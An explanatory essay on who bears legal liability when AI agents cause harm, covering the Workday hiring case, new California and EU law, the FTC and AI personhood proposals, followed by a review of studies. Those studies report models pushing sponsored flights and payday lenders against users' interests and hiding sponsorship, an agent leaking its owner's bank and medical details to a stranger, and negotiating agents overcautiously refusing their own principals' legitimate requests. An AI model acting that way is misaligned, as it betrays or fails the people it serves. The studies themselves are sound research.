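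The federal statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a software company can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because his complaint described software that recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. By contrast, she reasoned, a spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty.

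She also refused to distinguish between software and a person in an office reading résumés. In an older case, an outside firm calculated retirement benefits from tables that favoured men, and an appeals court held the firm liable as the employer's agent. Under Workday's argument, the firm could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

The agent in Lin's ruling is the company Workday, so she did not need to decide whether a program can be an agent in law. Her use of agency is also unusual because agency law mostly makes principals answer for their agents, but here the agent has to answer for its own conduct. Lin showed why this might be necessary by imagining a software company that secretly designs its product to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know about it and so could not be liable for intentional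 discrimination, which means nobody would be liable unless the software company was liable as their agent.

Mobley had no evidence of such a plan, and Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Ayres and Balkin recommend this kind of objective standard.

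A principal must have the right to control its agent, which is a difficulty for the theory because employers cannot see how Workday's software scores people. Chang replies that the right is enough, even if the principal never uses it. Employers can switch features off, change their settings, overrule individual results or end the contract. A client cannot dictate a lawyer's professional judgement either, but the lawyer is still the client's agent.

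In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this step. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 Lin ruled on claims under California employment law. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she held that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were.

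On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject proposed classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also compared applicants' accounts of 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with their accounts of nearly 500 that had not. In both groups, applicants reported rejection or silence. That comparison proves little by itself, because most job applications end that way anyway. It would be more useful to know how often each outcome occurred in each group. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

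### Provider against deployer

In its November filing Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". If that is true, the employers made the decisions. An employer facing a lawsuit over the same rejection would want to show that its recruiters never saw the application. Each company's best defence is therefore evidence against the other, although a court can hold both liable.

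Human review sharpens the conflict. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to keep people meaningfully involved in hiring decisions, because employers will probably remain the targets of discrimination lawsuits whatever happens to Workday. Under Chang's test, a software company is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. An employer that follows Fellows's advice may therefore reduce the risk of discrimination and strengthen its supplier's defence. If it leaves everything to the software instead, both it and the supplier remain exposed to liability, since delegating a decision does not remove the employer's duty.

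The companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract. Chang regards this as the normal solution and points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced liability as agents for decades. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis appears in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), warns that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. A rejected applicant can sue whichever company the statute covers, and the companies then have to settle between themselves who pays.

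If an employer downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own computers, Chang would hold only the employer liable, because the employer never delegated anything to the company that published the model.

### New laws in California and Europe

Under California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would conflict with this rule in a Californian court.

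Claimants still need an existing ground for suing, such as negligence or a defective product, because the statute does not create a new right to compensation. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or share the fault with someone else. Workday could therefore still blame employers, but not its own software.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or the company's servers. In the United States, the outcome can depend on whether a court treats software as a product or a service. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a company can be liable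 for a harmful product however careful it was, while a claim over a service usually depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

Under the directive, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts will consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates. A deployer that substantially modifies the software can count as a manufacturer. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

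However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes, and data that the owner uses professionally even in part. If an AI agent permanently deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim for the cost of restoring them. Someone whose agent only wastes money has no claim under the directive, nor does an applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects, and both would have to rely on other laws.

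### The FTC and "rogue" AI

A public authority can also pursue a company without waiting for a customer to sue. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), set out his position on 25 September 2026, after several AI companies had admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him on a tool that does what someone tells it to: "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'" Ferguson criticised describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability for what they had caused. He thought it too early for new laws and wanted to enforce the existing ones.

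Within a week, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for safety. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents and the handling of consumers' data. In October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, before Ferguson spoke.

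Ferguson's argument uses the language of the first view, but it makes the AI companies responsible because they were using the tool, running the agents themselves. It is less clear how the argument applies when a customer gives the instruction. In 2024 Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer because other people might use a general-purpose product to deceive, and the FTC cancelled the order after he became chairman. The two positions are consistent if a company answers for what it does with its own software but not for every misuse by customers. An AI agent's mistake on a customer's ordinary errand falls somewhere between those two cases.

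The choice of law also matters. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone meant harm, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that laws that require intent are poorly suited to autonomous agents, which is the gap that worried Ayres and Balkin.

### Instructions that no provider foresaw

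A provider could object that it never knows what its users will ask for. A general-purpose assistant may receive millions of requests, many of them incomplete or misleading, and may combine websites and tools in new ways. If the provider could not have predicted what happened, it seems unfair to call the result the provider's act.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, rejects this argument when developers rely only on the novelty or complexity of the events that led to an injury. Courts took a similar approach in older cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords still imposed liability because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

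A provider can know that people leave things out of their instructions, that shops attach subscriptions to cheap goods, and that an assistant will sometimes accept one, even though it cannot know that Ana will ask for a printer on a given day. The provider can test the assistant on a few hundred such offers and make it ask before agreeing to any recurring charge. Ayres and Balkin extend this reasoning to deliberate misuse, which a designer should expect and reduce. But the case against the provider weakens as a user puts more effort into getting round a reasonable safeguard.

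The reply can also extend liability too far. Everyone knows that language models make mistakes, so almost any error is foreseeable if a court describes it generally enough. A negligence rule would then make the company pay for every error. To avoid this, courts have to ask what precautions were available and what they would have cost. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence might help a manufacturer whose software fails in a completely new way, but it would hardly help one whose assistant overlooks a monthly fee.

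### The printer case

On this view, the provider has to answer for the order. This could mean that the provider itself bought the printer and owes the seller 140 euros for it, plus 12 euros a month for the ink. Few people would go that far, since Ana asked for a printer and has one on her desk. More plausibly, Ana is the buyer if the order binds her, and the provider has to compensate whoever suffers from its assistant's mistake.

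Ana's claim would depend on whether a reasonable shopping service would have asked her before it accepted the subscription. If so, she could recover the ink charges she owes until she can cancel, and whatever she loses on a printer she cannot return. In California the provider could not argue in its defence that the assistant chose the subscription autonomously, but it could argue that her instruction was unclear. The EU directive would not help her, because the printer has not injured anyone or damaged anything.

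If the order does not bind Ana, the seller can claim from the provider the same compensation that a human assistant would owe for ordering without authority. But the seller may have to bear some of the loss, because by paying the provider a commission for bringing in customers, it has made the provider partly its own representative.

The seller, as the deployer, also answers for its own program. If that program had told the assistant that the ink was optional, the seller would be in much the same position as Air Canada and could not blame the company that supplied the software.

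The provider should have told Ana about the commission. If it advertises that the assistant looks for the best deal, its silence could be a deceptive practice, which the FTC could pursue in the United States. Ana might also be able to claim the commission if the law held the provider to the standard of a human adviser.

Ana's claim for the printer and the ink is less certain. The provider may be able to show that it tested the assistant on hundreds of subscription offers, that the assistant asked the user in nearly all of them, and that no affordable precaution would have caught this one. If so, the provider was not careless, and under a negligence rule Ana cannot recover any loss from it.

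## Fourth view: the program or the network needs a legal standing of its own

When a careful provider's assistant makes a bad purchase, Ana may have to bear the loss even though nobody did anything wrong. Some lawyers would therefore give the program legal standing of its own, so that it could owe duties or pay for damage. Others think that harm often comes from a network of people, companies and programs, and would make the network pay.

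### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) supplied the argument that motivates this view. It starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they have control over it, which means they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between several courses of action. This condition is easy to apply to ordinary machines because the manual describes what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results as long as the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. If a candle burns down a house while working as it should, the person using it is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

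Machines that go on learning after delivery do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns to adapt to a building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly business meeting. Nobody in the building chose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes. Human supervisors often can't prevent them, because the machine works too fast or has more information than they do. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, so he expects more and more harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

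In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) describe a lawsuit over losses of this kind. Samathur Li Ki-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, had invested through a computer called K1, which searched online sources for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict US stock futures. On 14 February 2018 he lost over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, and he sued the broker for $23 million. According to Beckers and Teubner, an investor cannot recover losses under current law if the people involved met their duties and only the machine failed.

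The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. He infers that someone who could not predict a particular act is not responsible for it, but the courts rejected that inference in the case of the boy burned by the paraffin lamp. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the courts' rule to AI agents. Published incidents have shown that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things that nobody can undo, so a deployer ought to know that its own agent might. The unpredictability is then part of the risk the deployer took.

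Somebody also decided to use the machine. Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the individual mistake. The distinction makes sense for blame but matters less for compensation, because the law can make people pay without blaming them. In many countries, for example, dog owners have to pay for bites they could not have predicted. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the legal gap look wider than it is.

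Today's AI agents also differ from Matthias's lifts in that the language models behind them do not normally retrain themselves after every task, so a provider can at least test the version it releases. They are hard to predict mainly because nobody can work out their future behaviour from the billions of numbers inside them, a problem he had already described for neural networks. There are still cases in which everyone took reasonable care and no stricter rule applies, but somebody has lost money.

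### Programs as legal persons

Different legal persons hold different rights and duties. A company can own property but cannot vote. Roman law gave rights to temples, and in a twentieth-century Indian case a court appointed a lawyer for a family idol in a dispute over who should keep it. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, therefore looked at which rights and duties a program would need to serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit.

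In this thought experiment, a program at first only helps a human trustee to invest and make payments. Once it invests better than people do, those who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow the program's advice, and one human ends up signing papers for thousands of trusts. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

A program that loses the trust's money has no money of its own to repay it. Solum suggests that the program could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. But insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can imprison a program. Solum replies that if we punish trustees to deter theft, there is no need to punish a program incapable of stealing, though he concedes that other theories of punishment complicate this argument. The assumption that a program cannot steal was safer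 for his simple investment program than it is for AI agents that promise one tablet to two buyers.

The European Parliament (2017) brought the idea into politics with a non-binding resolution on robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for the damage robots cause. One was to make the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Others were compulsory insurance, as for cars, and compensation funds. An EU register would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its number to find out who had paid into its fund and the limits of liability for damage to property. The Parliament added that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

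Several lawyers have suggested attaching a fund to a single program, similar to the *peculium* of ancient Rome. A Roman slave could not own property, but a master could let a slave manage some money or a business, which was called the *peculium*. People who traded with the slave could generally sue the master, but only up to the value of this fund. If a provider put 1,000 euros behind an assistant that then caused a loss of 1,500 euros, the victim could collect 1,000. People dealing with the assistant would know that there was some money to claim, and the provider would know the most it could lose.

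Roman slavery was unjust because the law treated human beings as property. The arrangement does show that a fund can work without a new legal person, since the creditors sued the master.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would give programs duties but not necessarily any rights. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law if their principals told them to. The danger is greatest in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. Under their proposal, an AI agent would be a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat the agent's acts as the agent's own and impose duties on it. They argue that rights and duties can be separated, because the law already protects young children and rivers without expecting them to obey it.

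A program would qualify only if it could reason about a legal rule and change its behaviour accordingly. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

A court could get a similar result by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, doubts that this comparison will work for long, because AI agents may soon do things that no human can, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or handing work to copies of themselves. The comparison also cannot cover rules written only for programs. O'Keefe adds that employers are liable for an employee's act only if the employee did something wrongful, so a court could not hold a user or a company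 liable as an AI agent's employer unless the agent had breached a duty. This requirement could matter for start-ups like the one imagined in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), whose founder relies on a team of AI agents that no human oversees.

But legislators could fill that gap without creating a new status. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models liable for injuries to third parties if the model behaved in a way that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong by an adult human of sound mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also prefer a legal fiction, which they call Operational Agency, to personhood.

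Duties are of little use if programs don't comply with them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts the idea of a legal actor that is not a person, but objects that developers cannot program a trained model to obey the law the way they program a rule into ordinary code. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to obey the law by default either, and would therefore require developers and principals to make sure that they do. An entity with duties but no rights owns nothing, so a victim seeking compensation would still need a person or a company to sue.

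### Action spread across a network

These proposals assume that one can point to a program and say that it acted. *Where the action is* (Rammert, 2008), by a German sociologist of technology, describes agency as a matter of degree and as distributed among humans, machines and programs. A hammer moves only when somebody swings it, an adaptive heating system responds to the temperature, and linked programs may coordinate with one another. A flight depends on pilots, an autopilot and air traffic controllers, so "the pilot flew the passengers to Lisbon" is a convenient summary, as is "Ana bought a printer". Rammert gives a fuller description of what happened, but it does not settle who should pay for a purchase.

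In *Digital Personhood?*, Teubner (2018) tries to settle such questions by matching legal forms to risks. If a single program makes unpredictable decisions for a principal, Teubner would give it just enough legal capacity to make contracts in the principal's name. The program's misbehaviour would itself be a breach of duty, and the company behind it would have to pay even if none of its staff had been careless. This would close the liability gap in Ana's case.

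Sometimes people and programs work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Beckers and Teubner illustrate this with a partly invented version of the Panama Papers investigation, in which journalists used software to sort a huge number of documents about tax practices. If the journalists then accused an innocent company, it might be impossible to tell whether they or the software had made the mistake. Beckers and Teubner would treat the humans and the software as one association, whose members would be liable for what it did as a whole.

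When many programs with different owners influence one another, as in the flash crash, it is unclear even which programs belong to the group. US prosecutors accused a single trader of helping to cause the crash with deceptive orders, but Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to similar programs that reinforced one another's trades. Making each program an electronic person would not help, because the victims would still have to find the one responsible. Beckers and Teubner would make the industry pay through a fund.

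### How a shared fund would pay

Suppose a law requires every company that runs trading agents in a certain market to pay into a shared compensation fund. The agents together handle 10 billion euros of business a year, so a levy of 0.1% raises 10 million. One afternoon the agents drive one another to absurd prices, and customers lose 14 million euros. To claim from the fund, each customer would have to prove the loss and show that the agents' trading caused it, but would not have to identify the agent responsible.

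The fund would pay out its 10 million euros and then collect the other 4 million from the companies according to their share of the business. A company with 2% would owe another 80,000 euros. If the records later showed that one company had manipulated prices, the fund could reclaim the money from that company. Many countries have a similar fund for road accidents, financed by insurers, which compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers.

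Careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless the levy depended on each company's record. Companies abroad might refuse to contribute. One trader's loss is often another's gain, so the law would also have to specify which losses deserve compensation. It is also not obvious where one market ends. Teubner would have the law draw each pool's boundary around a "digital problem area" suited to managing the risk collectively, which leaves lawmakers a lot to decide.

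Teubner describes all three of his solutions as forms of limited legal personhood for non-human actors. But the fund doesn't seem to require legal personhood for the programs. It could be an ordinary public body with human managers and a bank account, and the programs would only determine which companies contribute and when the fund pays.

### An empty defendant

Critics of electronic personhood fear that companies would use it to avoid paying. A group of governments created the International Tin Council to manage the price of tin, and the Council ran out of money when the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors tried to recover their money from the governments. The House of Lords held that the governments did not owe the Council's debts, because the creditors had made their contracts with the Council, which had its own legal personality.

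A provider could arrange something similar on purpose. It could register each assistant as a separate person with 200 euros in its account, keep the commissions for itself and leave anyone with a loss of 5,000 euros to sue the assistant. This fear was reasonable because the European Parliament's list had included limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. Courts only rarely hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, and an autonomous program might have nobody controlling it.

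Temples, idols and companies are also fairly weak precedents for giving software legal standing. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal persons of this kind have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Some AI agents act without any identifiable human in that role. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, and that the real problem is enforcement.

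Defenders of legal standing can answer that the danger comes from particular privileges, such as limited liability. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* discusses the law professor Nadia Batenka's proposal for a sliding scale of legal standing rather than an all-or-nothing status. A legislature could, for example, let a program make contracts but require insurance and keep the provider liable for anything the insurance did not cover. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise give the program duties without removing those of its developers and users.

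The more completely these safeguards protect victims, the less the program's separate standing achieves. If the provider has to pay whatever the program cannot, the law could make the provider pay from the start. This applies to nearly every shopping assistant, because a company provides it. A compulsory fund would be more useful for a program that keeps running after its owner has disappeared, since the fund might be the only money a victim could reach.

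### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* still sees momentum towards legal rights for AI in at least some places, citing companies that have used free-speech arguments to defend themselves in lawsuits over their chatbots.

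The idea of separate legal standing has lost support in Europe, though it has not been banned. A 2020 European Parliament resolution stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and the new Product Liability Directive puts liability on companies.

The state laws would probably not prevent a shared fund, which doesn't require any program to be a person. It is less certain whether they would prevent giving programs duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that a legal actor is not a legal person, but a court might see little difference. O'Keefe also lists as an advantage that the new status would make it easier to grant AI agents rights later. Legislators who voted for a ban may consider that a reason to reject the status.

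### The printer case

If Ana's assistant had limited legal capacity, the rules on authority would still decide whether the order bound her. If the order did not bind her, the assistant itself would owe the seller compensation. If the seller lost 30 euros of profit, it could claim that amount from the assistant's fund or insurer. It could also have checked the register before accepting the order.

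If the order did bind Ana, she could claim her loss from the provider because the assistant accepted a monthly charge without asking her. In Teubner's version, the provider could no longer defeat this claim by showing how carefully it had tested the assistant, because the assistant's own breach would be enough to make the provider pay.

The commission is a harder case because the provider received it. If Ana could sue only the assistant, she might collect something from its fund while the provider kept the commission.

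A law-following assistant might have bought the same printer, since accepting an expensive ink subscription is legal. But the seller's program could have broken the law. If Ana lives in the European Union and the program told her assistant that she could not return the printer, it denied her a right she probably has.

A shared fund would pay her nothing, because it is clear which program offered the subscription and which accepted it. Her claim would be different if ink cost 12 euros a month only because several sellers' pricing programs had pushed one another's prices up.

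## Whether programs serve the people they act for

The four views' disagreement about who should pay for Ana's printer is partly about facts. If shopping assistants nearly always buy what their users want, it is reasonable to treat the order as Ana's own act, because she benefits from the good purchases and can accept an occasional bad one. It is much less reasonable if the provider, the shop or a stranger can make the assistant serve their own purposes without her noticing.

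Several failures would look the same to Ana. The provider may have told the assistant to favour sellers who pay commission. The shop may have put the printer with the ink subscription at the top of its page. Or the assistant may have misjudged what she wanted without anyone steering it. Since 2025, researchers have separated these causes by changing one thing at a time and comparing what the agents do.

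### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*) examined what happens when a company earns more from one choice than from another. They had 23 language models recommend flights for a booking company. In the main experiment, two flights suited the customer, but the one from a sponsoring airline cost nearly twice as much. The system prompt suggested that the model prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so an airline's reputation could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

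Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 48.6% of the time to poorer customers.

These rates amount to disloyalty only if the company presents its assistant as working for the customer. In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in all but one case, and their rates often exceeded 90%.

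Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1% and 20% and the customer's wealth between $400 and $200,000. They then fitted an equation in which the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation are the sum of three terms. The first is a constant, which measures how much the model favours the sponsored flight regardless of the other two terms. The second depends on the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and the third on the commission in dollars. The constant was moderate to high for almost all models. Most also responded to the cost to the customer, but they responded inconsistently to the size of the commission, so they don't seem to have been maximising the company's revenue. A mild hint was enough to shift their recommendations, even when the company had little to gain.

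In the second experiment, the customer had already decided to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times in these replies, but an average of 21% left out the price and 65% did not make clear that the alternative was sponsored. Claude Opus 4.5, which favoured sponsors comparatively rarely in the first experiment, left out the sponsorship in nearly all such replies.

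The third experiment concerned a customer in serious financial trouble. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which charge very high interest, when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models promoted them in at least 60% of trials, but Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

A partial replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), covered two OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, less often than in the original study. The two OpenAI models promoted the payday lender in all 200 trials, which was as bad as the original result. Users who added a request for a comparison table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, received far fewer sponsored recommendations.

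People do act on such recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 participants choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Unknown to the participants, a fifth of the books were sponsored. The chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which they chose sponsored books.

None of this shows that any company currently gives its assistant such instructions. OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT, but places them below the answer rather than within it, according to the marketing company Goodie. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions, whereas a company could train a preference into the model. Their assistants recommended flights without searching real websites or paying for anything.

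### Shops that steer the buyer

Even if a provider took no commissions, its assistant would still have to use shops that other companies designed. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop to test how much a shop's design matters. It displayed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly varying the positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose something suitable for a typical person.

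All three models preferred the top row but differed about the columns. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if that product were moved to the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list instead of a page. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, which a user would have had no reason to expect.

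Labels also affected which products were chosen. In the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues used, a label multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by a fixed factor. For the label "Overall Pick" and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the factor was about 6.7, which would raise a 10% chance to nearly 43%. The same label would raise a 10% chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9% with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" label would lower it slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

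Sellers could exploit such preferences. Allouah and colleagues asked another model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite had no significant effect in three quarters of cases, but in the rest it raised the product's share of purchases by 9 to 24 percentage points.

It is hard to say how many of these choices were mistakes, because the request was vague and several products might have been suitable. People also favour the top of a page, and the experiment had no human shoppers for comparison. But some choices were clearly wrong. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time.

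*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in nine simulated marketplaces, for goods and services ranging from groceries to holiday lodging. Each request was written so that exactly one product met it best. The agents did each task once in a neutral shop and once in a shop that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, preselected extras and charges that appear late. Both shops had the same products and prices.

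On average, models from five families bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales techniques. The most robust model, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the simulated general store, sponsored placement alone reduced its success rate from 100% to 63.3%.

Allouah and colleagues measured a slight aversion to sponsored products, which seems to conflict with this, but they tested the effect of the label on a product whose position did not change. A seller who pays for sponsorship usually gets a better position as well. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, agents looked at an inferior product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the product moved to a sponsored position near the top, they bought it in 48 of 60 runs.

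Late charges resemble Ana's problem most closely. In another test, the search results showed only the basic price of one product, and the price of the version the user needed appeared on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and it was this product each time.

More reasoning helps programs resist sales techniques, but not in every case. In the general store with all eight techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs on its low reasoning setting and 90.0% on its high one. Li and colleagues also tested a larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages. There, on the high setting, the model bought the best product in 90.0% of runs in the neutral shop but in none of the 50 runs with the sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped at the first page and bought something acceptable.

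Newer models therefore still have the bias towards prominent products that Allouah and colleagues found in 2025. Simple comparison errors are now less of a problem, at least in neutral shops. Li and colleagues never let the marketplace favour the best product, but real shops sometimes promote exactly what the customer needs, so the 17.3% is not an estimate of how often assistants succeed in real shops.

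### Strangers and opponents

An assistant may deal with outsiders who want its user's information, as well as sellers who want money. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues tested an agent with access to its owner's email, which included bank and medical details among routine messages. When someone other than the owner asked about the emails, the agent disclosed those details even though the request hadn't mentioned them. This was a case study, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the person who made the request is responsible for the harm. The owner would presumably also want to know why the agent followed a stranger's request.

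Negotiation makes this problem harder, because the agent has to talk to the other side without revealing everything. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used car sale. The seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and tells the agent to keep this minimum secret. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, agrees to $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave, or mentions that the seller seems eager. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the seller, such as to summarise the seller's own notes.

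Li and Shi tested 13 models in 36 such situations, with three different sets of instructions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, with a mix of leaks and unnecessary refusals. Three others failed in more than half, mostly by refusing requests their own principals were entitled to make. In a new set of situations, GPT-5 failed 93% of the time. These overcautious models would have scored very well on a test that counted only leaks.

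Neither a set of seven written rules nor additional training solved the problem. Each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is structural, but their evidence covers only the methods they tried. Bojie Li works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an agent that negotiates customers' bills by phone.

### How well agents convey what people want

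Even without interference, an agent can pursue only what its principal manages to tell it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal divided $4,000 between them. At a price of $19,500, for example, the seller gained $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked and received a bonus that depended on the average gain.

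The agents' results varied at least as much as when people haggled with each other directly, even though everyone had the same goal and the agents might have been expected to level out differences in bargaining skill. The wording of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation. The participants' own characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Switching to better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

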